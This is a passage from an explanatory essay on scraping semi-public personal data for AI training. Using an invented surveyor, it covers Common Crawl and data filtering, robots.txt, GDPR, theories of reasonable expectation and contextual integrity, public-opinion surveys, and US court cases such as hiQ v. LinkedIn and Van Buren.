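# Scraping semi-public personal data: reasonable expectations, and whether AI models should inherit the fault

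## How personal information gets from a web page into a model's answer

Web scraping is the automated copying of web pages, usually in bulk. Search engines have relied on it since the 1990s, and academics, price-comparison sites and marketing firms use it too. It now also supplies much of the text and many of the pictures used to train generative AI, which is software, such as chatbots and image generators, that produces new content. The collection of text or images used to train a model is called its corpus.

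Many scraped pages are about people. Much of the information on them is semi-public, meaning that some strangers can reach it, but either whoever shared it had a limited audience or purpose in mind, or it is hard to find in practice. It falls between plainly public information, such as a minister's speech, and plainly secret information, such as a record on a hospital's server.

An invented person will help to make it concrete. Ruth Keane is a quantity surveyor in Cork, and four items about her are online:

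- **Her work profile**, on a professional networking site, which visitors can read without an account.
- **A post in a patient forum**, where she described the side effects of her epilepsy medicine under a nickname. Reading the forum takes a free account.
- **A photograph of her at a march** in support of asylum seekers. A friend took it and put it on his own social media page. He meant it for people they both know, but he left the page open to anyone.
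- **Her home address**, on a résumé from 2015. A college where she trained put the résumé on its website for employers and never took it down. Ruth has forgotten about it, and she still lives there.

### From the page to the archive

The résumé has the simplest route, but several parties may be involved even at the start. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a very large image dataset, distinguishes four roles. The data subject is the person the information describes, the uploader puts it online, the site host runs the website, and the owner holds the copyright. Ruth is the subject and owner of her résumé, while the college is both uploader and host. Her friend is the uploader and owner of the photograph, a social media company is the host, and Ruth is only the subject and may not know that the picture exists.

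Next, a crawler, which is a scraping program that follows links, works through a list of addresses. It requests each page, saves the reply and adds any links it finds to the list. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, calls crawling without collection criteria untargeted scraping. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for consultation in July, the board warns that the operator of such a crawler may have limited knowledge of what personal data the crawler is gathering. The crawler reaches Ruth's résumé through a link on the college's page for employers, without anyone having decided to collect it.

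The crawler in this case belongs to Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has published free archives of web pages since 2008. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, traces the nonprofit's origin to a worry that Google's store of web data would give the company a monopoly on innovation. Common Crawl set out to give researchers and small firms the same kind of material, and AI developers became its main users only in recent years. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion pages at addresses it had never visited before. The archive is still a sample of the web, and *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a longer report, explains that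 the crawl favours domains that many other sites link to. One crawl might well miss a résumé on a minor college's website, and the next might collect it.

Common Crawl does not alter its archive files after publishing them. When a publisher asks for removal, according to the organisation's executive director, Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but does not edit the old files. If the college deletes the résumé tomorrow, a copy from 2017 will remain in that year's archive.

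Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, while nearly every other developer that discloses its sources uses Common Crawl. Common Crawl provided more than 80 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

### From the archive to the answer

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, duplicates and abuse, so a dataset maker filters it before developers train on it. The maker may work for the developer or may be an unrelated group that publishes the result for anyone to use. Baack lists the usual methods: keeping one language, most often English; removing pages that contain words on a blocklist; removing duplicates; and scoring the remaining pages with a classifier, a program that compares each page with a sample of writing the maker considers good. For Pile-CC, a popular corpus, that sample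 consisted of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. These methods sort pages by language, decency and style, so a tidy English résumé would probably pass.

Filters for personal information, such as one that deletes any string of digits shaped like a telephone number, miss some of it. Hong and colleagues studied this problem in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. The dataset's makers had run face-detection software so that the faces could be blurred, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million real faces. They also estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés.

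Next, the developer trains the model. It cuts the corpus into tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each attempt to improve later predictions. The finished model consists of those numbers and has no separate file containing Ruth's résumé. It can still retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Developers later fine-tune the model to follow instructions better, and they can also use this stage to teach it to decline certain requests.

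The last step is the user's question. If a man who has met Ruth only once asks a chatbot where she lives, it may give her address, give a wrong address just as confidently, or decline. A correct answer need not come from training, because many chatbots search the web while they compose a reply. AI companies run separate crawlers for training and search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPTBot as a collector of training data, OAI-SearchBot as a crawler for AI search, and ChatGPT-User as a visitor that fetches pages for individual users' queries. If the chatbot found Ruth's résumé by live search, she can largely fix the problem by getting the college to delete it, but if the address came from the model itself, deleting the résumé won't remove the address from the model.

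### Degrees of access between secret and public

Her other three items start from places that are less open than the college's website, at least on paper. The main degrees are these.

| Degree of access | Who can read the page | What a scraper has to do | Ruth's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open page | Anyone | Request it | Résumé |
| Page that a site shows to logged-off visitors | Anyone, for as long as the site and the account holder allow it, and sometimes only in a shortened form | Request it, perhaps within a limit on visits | Work profile, photograph |
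| Free account | Anyone who registers | Register and log in | Forum post |
| Paid account | Anyone who pays | Pay and log in, or exploit a weak paywall | |
| Approved group | People whom a moderator admits | Gain admission, or get a copy from a member | |
| Leaked copy | Anyone who finds the copy | Request the copy | |

The order of the rows is a poor guide to how exposed a person feels. The résumé is in the most open row, yet of the four items it is the one Ruth would be most surprised to see again. The EDPB suggests that scrapers leave out data behind a login, and also freely accessible data when people cannot be considered reasonably aware that it is accessible. One of its examples is a social network whose technical interface gives a scraping service more than an ordinary user sees, such as timestamps and access statistics.

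The rows also separate crawlers less neatly than they separate people. Some paywalls are only a script that runs in the reader's browser and covers the text. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, replying on its mailing list to Nayak's *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025), explained that its crawler cannot detect such a paywall because the crawler does not run the script. Skrenta's statement that Common Crawl does not go behind paywalls is therefore a fair account of its methods, but the archive may still contain articles that a publisher meant to sell.

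Access also changes, while an archive keeps the page as it was on the day of the crawl. In another thread on the list, Zhang's *Questions on News Common Crawl data* (2025), Lindahl recalled that Common Crawl used to copy *New York Times* pages because they were public, and stopped once the newspaper blocked its crawler. If Ruth's friend closes his page next week, the photograph moves down the table, but this doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already made.

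### Robots.txt, terms of service and login walls

A website that does not want scrapers has three common tools, and they differ a good deal in what they can enforce.

Robots.txt is a file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers, or automated visitors, may or may not copy. Its rules can apply to all crawlers or to particular ones, and two lines are enough to exclude Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from an entire site. Crawlers may copy any page that no rule covers. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994. The formal internet standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and states that they are not a form of access authorisation. It advises sites that need real control to make visitors prove who they are, because listing a page in robots.txt makes its existence public.

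Compliance therefore depends on good faith. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites earlier research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed robots.txt. Bots in general are less reliable. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that they comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some operators promise to obey but mostly do not. Impersonation also weakens rules that name a particular crawler. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns site owners that other crawlers falsely use its name.

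A US judge has taken much the same view of robots.txt as its creators, that it does not control access to a website. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt file and so circumvented a technological barrier, which US copyright law forbids. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. The ruling settles only whether robots.txt is such a barrier, and ignoring it might still be wrong on other grounds.

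Robots.txt also offers less protection because many sites began blocking AI crawlers only in 2023, after the 2014–2022 crawls that supplied CommonPool's links. Hong and colleagues add that, at the time of their audit, the software that downloads the images did not check sites' current robots.txt rules.

Terms of service are the written conditions for using a site. They can forbid scraping, and a site can close a scraper's account or sue for breach of contract. They do not physically prevent copying, and the site has to find out who did it. They also work best against someone who has clicked "I agree". A crawler that reads Ruth's work profile without an account has not done this, which makes any agreement harder to prove.

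A login wall does keep CCBot away from Ruth's forum post, because the server withholds the page until the visitor logs in, and CCBot never does. But a less scrupulous scraper can register for a free account in a minute, and any member can paste her post onto an open page where CCBot may find it.

The site host controls all three tools. Ruth cannot edit the forum's robots.txt or enforce its terms against a scraper, and the forum's owner may have its own reasons for allowing or blocking AI companies.

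### The vocabulary of data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Ruth some standing of her own. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether it is public or not. All four items qualify, including the forum post if someone could reasonably connect the nickname to her. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how data is used, acts unlawfully without a legal basis for using personal data. A legal basis is one of the grounds the regulation accepts, such as consent. The EU is negotiating amendments to the regulation, but the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in October 2026 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

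These terms apply separately at each step. When a developer trains on a dataset that someone else scraped, the EDPB holds that each is in principle responsible for its own processing, and that the scraper is not normally responsible for the re-use. If the developer hires a scraper and gives it detailed instructions, the developer will generally be the controller of the scraping too. Either way, the controller needs a legal basis before it scrapes personal data or re-uses what others have scraped. The lack of a robots.txt file does not provide one, because the board does not accept it as consent.

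### The collecting and the model

Whether it was wrong to collect Ruth's information depends on the page, the scraper's methods and what she was entitled to expect. Whether the model inherits any fault in the collection is a separate question, and the answers can differ. Suppose a scraper registers under a false name and copies the whole patient forum, and a model trained on it, among billions of other pages, retains nothing about Ruth. The collection looks wrong, yet it is hard to point to anything in the model that is hers. In the case of the résumé, the crawler copied an open page and obeyed every rule on the site, but years later a chatbot gives her address to a man she met once.

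People who think a fault in how data was collected carries over to the model call this taint. They have to explain how the fault passes from the archive to the dataset maker to the developer, since these may be three organisations that have never dealt with one another.

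## What makes an expectation about accessible information reasonable

Ruth Keane posted on the patient forum to compare experiences with other people with epilepsy. Whether a scraper wrongs her by copying the post depends partly on what she could reasonably expect, and people in this debate use "reasonable expectation" in three senses, sometimes without noticing.

"Expectation" can mean a prediction about what will happen, acceptance of what a person would agree to if asked, or entitlement to what others owe her, whether or not she thinks they will deliver it. A man who leaves his bicycle unlocked outside a city station may well predict that someone will take it, but he doesn't accept the theft, and he is still entitled to find the bicycle where he left it. A councillor, by contrast, may hate seeing her voting record in the local paper, but she has no right to keep it out.

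For the purpose of judging a scraper, an expectation is reasonable if people are entitled to hold it. What people predict will happen to their information, and what they accept, are evidence of that entitlement, but neither is conclusive.

### Why prediction cannot be the test

US constitutional law took the phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone booth. Justice Harlan proposed protecting a person who actually expects privacy if society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court illustrated why the second condition matters. It imagined the government announcing on national television that its officers could now enter any home without a warrant. Viewers would stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court thought it obvious that this could not determine their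 rights.

Every company that scrapes personal data, and every news report about it, makes scraping a little more predictable. If predictability made scraping permissible, AI developers could make it permissible simply by continuing to do it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of leading developers' privacy policies, found that most of these developers disclose that their training sets probably contain personal data. If reasonable expectations were just accurate predictions, someone who read those policies would lose a protection that a neighbour who hadn't read them would keep.

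What people can predict still matters, because they decide what to post partly by guessing who will see it. Someone who had a clear warning and a real alternative has a weaker complaint than someone who didn't expect the practice. But the complaint is weaker because the person had a choice, and a practice can be very common without giving anyone a choice. European regulators treat people's actual awareness as one of several factors.

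### The view that exposure ends the claim

Many people think that once Ruth's information is open to strangers, she has no further say over which strangers read it or what they do with it. They usually argue that she chose this. Social networks let users decide who sees a post, and according to the Hamburg data protection authority, Meta trains its AI only on posts whose visibility the user has not restricted. A user who could have limited a post to friends, and did not, has in effect said who may read it. A US appeals court reasoned similarly when it doubted that LinkedIn users with public profiles kept an expectation of privacy in them. Ruth's work profile fits this argument well, because she wrote it for strangers, hopes that some of them are recruiters, and can hide it at any time.

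Anyone is also free to read the profile, remember it and write it down. A scraper does what a person could do by hand with enough time, and it is hard to say why a permitted act becomes wrong just because a machine does it faster.

In the United States, the First Amendment gives this freedom some protection. The Supreme Court held in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) that a state could not punish a television station for naming a rape victim whose name appeared in open court records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling data on which drugs doctors prescribed and using it for marketing, and it treated creating and sharing information as speech. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., allowed researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination to pursue a First Amendment challenge to the federal computer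 crime law, and compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Eugene Volokh, a US law professor, had argued in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000) that a right to control information about oneself is also a right to stop other people from speaking about one.

The free speech argument is strongest for scrapers like those researchers. A landlord who turns away Black tenants would want to block the collection of facts about his listings. If the law gave everyone the right to do so, it would most hinder people investigating the powerful. If it exempted deserving scrapers, officials would have to decide who deserved an exemption.

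The First Amendment only limits what the state may forbid. A neighbour who repeats a confidence is exercising free speech but may still be behaving badly. The cases also don't settle how far the Constitution protects copying a billion pages to train a commercial product. The Vermont law failed largely because it singled out marketers and their message, which a general privacy law need not do.

ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (March 2026) argues instead from the value of openness. Its author, Daniel Castro, works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He calls the open web a digital commons and argues that a model trained only on licensed newspapers and journals would cope badly with informal language, regional dialects and niche subjects. He also notes that US organisations produced 40 notable models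 in 2025 and the EU 3, and thinks access to data may partly explain the gap. That comparison is weak evidence, since American developers also have far more money. His point about language is stronger, because patient forums and old résumés contain kinds of writing that publishers don't sell.

Castro also argues that it is impractical for regulators to police training material, because a model mixes what it learns from billions of passages and nobody can easily isolate what one of them contributed. He would rather have the law act on harmful outputs. Developers would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, if they respected websites' opt-out signals, filtered out sensitive personal information and gave a general account of their training data. He responds to unease about the reuse itself by pointing out that society adapted to photography, recorded media and search engines.

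This position fits some of Ruth's four items better than others. The choice argument covers her work profile but barely applies to the résumé, which her college posted, or the photograph, which her friend posted. The safe harbour depends on signals from websites, and she controls none of them. ITIF would forbid systems to disclose "non-public personal information", but her address is on an open page, so a chatbot that gave it to a stranger might break no rule. Even if a law covers only outputs, lawmakers still have to decide which accessible facts are harmful to repeat, and that again raises the question of what people are entitled to expect.

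### Practical obscurity and the sum of small facts

The opposing view is that information can be neither secret nor free for anyone to use. Its best-known legal source is the 1989 US Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked for the FBI's "rap sheet" on a man from a family with alleged links to organised crime. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, most of which are already on record at some courthouse or police station. The journalists argued that he therefore had no privacy interest in the list. The Court disagreed because it saw a vast difference between papers that a diligent searcher might find around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The judgment popularised the term "practical obscurity", which means the protection people have when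 information about them is scattered or hard to find.

The location-tracking cases developed similarly. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the police followed a car with the help of a radio beeper, and the Court found no invasion of privacy, because anybody could have watched the car on the public road. It left open whether the same rule would apply to round-the-clock surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012) the police tracked a car by satellite for 28 days. The Court decided the case on the narrow ground that they had physically attached the device to the car, but five of the nine justices indicated that long-term tracking could itself violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that people do not give up all their privacy protection by going out in public, and that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more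 of a person's past phone locations.

These cases support an argument from aggregation, that facts which are harmless one at a time can be revealing together. Ruth's employer could learn her profession from the work profile, her politics from the photograph and her illness from the forum. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of AI agents that compile such profiles cheaply, also analyzes how social media users reacted to the risk. One typical post came from someone exposed by a university's promotional account, much as Ruth's college exposes her. The commenters were shocked at how easy the profiling was, and "consent" was the most prominent word in their requests for safeguards. People who comment on such posts are probably more worried than most, so the study is better evidence of why people object than of how many do.

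The legal cases have limits as well. *Reporters Committee* interpreted an exemption in a freedom of information statute, so it governs what a government agency may withhold and places no duty on a company that collects the same facts. *Carpenter* restrains the police, and the phone records in it were never open to the public. A training corpus is also a poor match for the FBI's clearinghouse, because Ruth's items are scattered among billions of others with nothing to connect them. A people-search site, or an agent told to find out everything it can about Ruth Keane, is much closer to the clearinghouse. ITIF itself acknowledges that agents could assemble detailed profiles from public and semi-private sources.

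Obscurity also has a circularity problem. If it is only a matter of how long a search takes, better software removes both the obscurity and the claim to privacy. *Carpenter* avoids this by fixing a baseline. The Court sought to preserve the degree of privacy against government that people had before the technology arrived, so the technology could not lower that baseline. Anyone who makes the same argument about web pages has to defend a baseline too, and explain why a search engine in 2015 was tolerable and a chatbot now is not.

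### "Public" and the principles that scraping breaks

*The Great Scrape* (2025), by the US law professors Solove and Hartzog, makes the fullest academic case against treating accessible data as free to take. It builds partly on Hartzog's article *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), which argues that people justify surveillance by calling information public without saying what they mean by "public".

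Calling information "public" might mean that it is widely known, is easy to find, or was on view for a long time. It might mean that an authority has designated it public, as when a legislature declares that court filings are public records. Or it might just mean "not private". Ruth's résumé is open to everyone but known to almost nobody, so "public" in the first sense is half true of it. No authority has designated it public. A scraper who calls it "not private" is assuming what needs to be argued.

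The principles behind most privacy laws date from the 1970s, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted them in 1980. Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping breaks eight of them. Scrapers tell people nothing, which violates transparency and leaves people unable to give or refuse consent. People also lose control over their data, since Ruth can't ask an unknown company to delete her address. Scrapers don't specify their purposes before collecting data, and they violate data minimisation by taking everything and keeping it indefinitely. Rules on onward transfer require a website to vet the firms it shares data with and bind them by contract, but scrapers take the data without being vetted or signing a contract. If anyone can do that, the website's duty to keep data secure means little. Solove and Hartzog also consider scraping unfair because it is hidden and exposes people to harm.

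The eight principles are an impressive list, but they condemn too much. A search engine also collects data without asking, for purposes it cannot specify in advance, and keeps what it finds. Solove and Hartzog concede that a ban on scraping would cripple the web and hurt journalists and researchers, and they propose that the law encourage scraping in the public interest and restrict it where it is harmful or risky. That may well be right, but it means that we have to separate good scrapers from bad ones by judging the public interest, not by applying the eight principles. People disagree more about whether a new language model serves the public interest than about whether a company told Ruth that it had her address.

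### Contextual integrity and the forum post

The American philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity allows finer distinctions between scrapers. She holds that information always moves within some social setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. A flow of information respects privacy when it fits those norms. Five parameters describe a flow: the person the information concerns (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the condition of transmission), such as confidence, consent, exchange or legal duty. Changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into a breach. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's landlord.

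The table fills in the parameters for Ruth's post, first as the members of the forum use it and then for three outsiders.

| Parameter | Other members | Search engine | Academic researcher | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth, under a nickname | The same | Ruth, as one patient among many | Ruth, if something links the nickname to her |
| Sender | Ruth | The forum, if it lets the engine in | The forum, or the researcher's own account | Whoever copied the post, perhaps without the forum's knowledge |
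| Recipient | People with epilepsy and those close to them | Anyone who types matching words | The study team, then its readers | The developer, then anyone who uses the model |
| Type of information | Experience of a medicine | The same, with a link to the discussion | A report of side effects, perhaps quoted | Text to learn from, and possibly a fact about Ruth |
| Condition of transmission | Mutual help | The forum's permission | Ethical review, sometimes consent | None that Ruth or the forum set |

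The search engine mainly changes who receives the post. Ruth's employer can now find it if he knows her nickname, but so can a newly diagnosed patient, and helping such patients is much of the forum's purpose. The link takes that patient to the whole discussion. If Ruth deletes the post, the engine will eventually drop it. The forum's owner might reasonably let the engine index the forum after telling the members.

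Many patients share the researcher's purpose, but that does not clearly make the flow of information acceptable. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* points out that some forums make consent to research a condition of joining, and argues that such consent is not freely given. *Ethical and legal considerations in social media research for health technology assessment*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients who post publicly are not always comfortable with research on their posts. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* cites research in which users of public forums thought commercial reuse inappropriate but were more willing to accept reuse for the greater good. Young people in the UK who took part in *#BeSeen*, a study of sharing self-harm images online, were mostly positive about research use of their posts but wanted researchers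 to ask.

The developer departs furthest from the forum's norms. The recipients are unlimited, the purpose is commercial and general, and deleting the post does not undo the collection. Under contextual integrity, the collection is therefore a clear violation. Whether the model also violates the forum's norms depends on what it has retained. An answer that connected Ruth's name with epilepsy would be a serious breach.

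When a new flow of information breaks with existing norms, Nissenbaum also asks whom it helps and harms, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Patients might write less candidly if they thought AI companies were reading, which would harm the forum. But a model that answers questions about epilepsy medicine well helps the same patients. Two careful people could judge the same case differently.

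### What people say they expect and accept

Surveys can show what people predict and accept, but not what they are entitled to. The usual starting point is Fiesler and Proferes (2018), *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, which predates generative AI. They surveyed American Twitter users in July 2016 through a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed responses from the 268 whose main account was public. Of these, 61 per cent had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 65 per cent said researchers should not "be able to use tweets in research without user permission".

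The detail is more interesting than the headline. Only about a fifth of the same people were uncomfortable with the general idea of research on tweets, and 53 per cent would have given permission for a tweet of theirs if a university researcher had asked. Discomfort depended on how the researchers went about it:

| How researchers would use the person's tweets | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
|---|---|
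| A computer program analyses the tweet and no human reads it | 17% |
| They analyse it along with millions of others | 21% |
| They use the person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
| They use a tweet that the person later deleted | 64% |
| They never inform the person | 67% |

AI training combines nearly all of these. A program processes the text along with billions of other passages, and people minded that kind of use least. But training may also take in someone's whole history, including what she has since deleted, and nobody tells her. People minded those things a good deal more, so the figures can support either side, depending on which features of training one thinks matter. Proferes resisted the comparison with watching people in a park. He told the University of Kentucky that "Twitter is a one-way mirror," whereas people in a park can see the observer and walk away.

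Opposition is higher in surveys on AI training. In May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 US adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on the open internet. 44 per cent were against, 20 per cent were in favour, and more than a third were undecided. The question also mentioned "large amounts of copyrighted data", so some respondents may have objected on behalf of authors.

A Canadian survey a year later found that 88 per cent of Canadians had some concern about the use of their personal information to train AI, 42 per cent were extremely concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025). The office's *2024-25 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) describes a telephone survey of 1,500 people aged 16 and over, which began in February 2025, and an online survey. The sample is good, but the question is loose because personal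 information could mean a public profile or a tax return. People can also be concerned about something and still put up with it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, which campaigns against Meta's AI training, commissioned a narrower study, in which the Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that almost 75 per cent had heard of the company's plans and 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The group treats the 7 per cent as evidence against Meta's claim that the training matches users' reasonable expectations. That follows only if expecting a practice means accepting it. If it means predicting the practice, the 75 per cent is the relevant figure, and it supports Meta's claim.

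In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) report a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners who build or study AI. They asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour; among the practitioners, 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour. They recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and social media, so the percentages may not hold for any wider population. They also discuss the answers mainly as opinions about copyright. The difference between the two groups is still notable because practitioners decide what goes into a corpus.

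These surveys used different questions and samples, and none asked specifically about semi-public material such as a forum post behind a free account. In all of them, most people who held a view did not accept training on their data without permission. Acceptance can shift with discussion. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of people on social networks that no single company runs, reports that participants worried about how developers obtain training data and wanted to be able to opt in or out, but that some noticed their own positions becoming more nuanced.

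*Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers for treating crowdsourced preferences as if they were privacy norms. A privacy norm may serve the common good even if individual respondents dislike it, or protect a minority that the majority would be willing to expose. Most councillors might object to newspapers printing their records, for example, but newspapers should still print them. Survey results are a starting point for identifying norms.

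### Unsettled norms and the pull of the status quo

The lack of a rule against using information in a way that wasn't yet possible doesn't make that use permissible. Defenders of scraping can fairly argue that when Ruth's college posted her résumé in 2015, nobody had a norm about training language models on résumés, so a developer who did it later can hardly have broken one. But the philosopher Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?*, quotes Nissenbaum's response that many new flows disturb people because they were previously impossible, whether or not they break an explicit rule. Orrù therefore treats the movement of information to a new context as a warning sign, and asks whoever wants to reuse it to show that the reuse fits the norms under which people shared it.

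Moving information between contexts is too broad a warning sign, because historians, biographers and journalists do it for a living. Orrù narrows the test with a distinction from the German lawyer Marion Albers between data, the recorded signs, and information, what somebody in a particular context can learn from them. Ruth's friend shared a photograph to show that they had been at the march. Somebody who measures the faces in it obtains information that he never meant to give. Samaritans Radar, a short-lived British app, watched chosen Twitter accounts for signs of suicidal intent. The tweets were public, but the people who wrote them had not meant to publish a psychiatric assessment, and the charity behind the app withdrew it within days.

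By this test, training a model on forum posts to write fluent English extracts little that the members had not already offered, while training one to detect epilepsy from writing style extracts a great deal. Orrù admits that it is unclear whether the protection should cover all unintended information or only sensitive kinds, such as health and politics, and that a list of forbidden purposes will always lag behind new techniques.

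Other critics, including the sociologist James Rule, think that contextual integrity relies too heavily on existing norms. A customary practice can be wrong, and people within one setting often disagree about what the custom is. Nissenbaum accepts some of this. She has written that norms can record "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and the long habit of treating violence at home as a private matter is an example. She replies that we should also ask whether a flow of information serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting, a test that an old norm can fail as readily as a new practice. Orrù adds that legislatures can change norms deliberately and democratically, and regards European data protection law as a partly successful case. The history of photography supports her. Society did adapt to the camera, as Castro observes, but partly by making new claims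 against photographers. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published their argument for a legal right to privacy in 1890, and Orrù thinks that the spread of photography probably prompted it.

The charge of conservatism also applies to the scrapers, because bulk copying is itself established practice by 2026, and a theory that simply deferred to established practice would now approve it. So anyone who relies on existing norms must say which year's norms they mean. The best candidate is the norms at the time the person shared the information, because she could still have decided not to share it then. For Ruth's résumé, that means the expectations of a trainee in 2015 whose college was showing her details to employers. Someone who joins the patient forum today, under a prominent notice that AI companies may train on its posts, has less to complain about than Ruth, if she could have joined another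 forum instead.

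## What courts have decided about permission to scrape

Expectations like Ruth Keane's have rarely come up in court. In most American scraping cases, a judge decides whether one company can stop another from copying its website. The rulings still affect Ruth because they help settle who may copy her work profile, and scrapers like to cite them as proof that nobody has a claim over an open page.

### The four claims that websites bring

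The United States has no general law on scraping, so websites borrow laws that Congress and the courts made for other purposes.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is an anti-hacking statute that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. It covers anyone who intentionally gets into a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. A website that sues under it usually also has to prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the act by having other companies fetch fares from behind Ryanair's login. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the required loss.

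A website that sues a scraper for breach of contract must show that its terms of service forbid what the scraper did and that the scraper agreed to them. If the scraper never opened an account, the website has to argue that browsing amounts to agreement, and judges generally accept this only where the visitor had clear notice of the terms. Even if the contract is valid, the claim may fail, because federal copyright law pre-empts (overrides) state-law claims that interfere with it.

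Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which here means servers. In the leading California case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent Intel's staff mass emails criticising the company. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged or slowed its computers. To win on this claim, a website therefore has to show that scraping impaired its servers or deprived it of their use for a substantial time.

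The newest claim against scrapers comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1201 forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and is best known for its use against software that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The website must show that the measure controls access, that it works with the copyright owner's authority, and that the material it protects is copyrighted. The claim appeals to websites because of the damages, which according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A large scraper may commit millions of these acts.

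A website can win on any of these claims without mentioning the people on its pages.

### hiQ, LinkedIn and the open page

hiQ Labs was a small San Francisco company that copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. One of its products, Keeper, estimated which of an employer's staff other firms were likely to poach. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, threatened it with the CFAA and set about blocking its software. hiQ sued first. Judge Edward Chen ordered LinkedIn to let it back in while the case went on, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order.

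The appeals judges compared violating the CFAA to breaking and entering. Someone who gets into a password-protected page without permission resembles a burglar. Nobody needs permission to read a page that is open to anyone with a browser, so LinkedIn had none to withdraw when it sent its letter.

While LinkedIn was appealing, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), its first full reading of the same words. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer, and his motive is irrelevant. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would criminalise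 employees for reading the news on a work computer. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can.

The Supreme Court then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ*. The judges reached the same result in April 2022, reasoning that a public web page has no gate to raise or lower. *Van Buren* supports that reasoning, but its footnote leaves open whether a website can close an open page by forbidding scraping in its terms. The *hiQ* ruling is binding only in the western states, and it was preliminary. The court found that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, which was enough to keep the order in place until trial.

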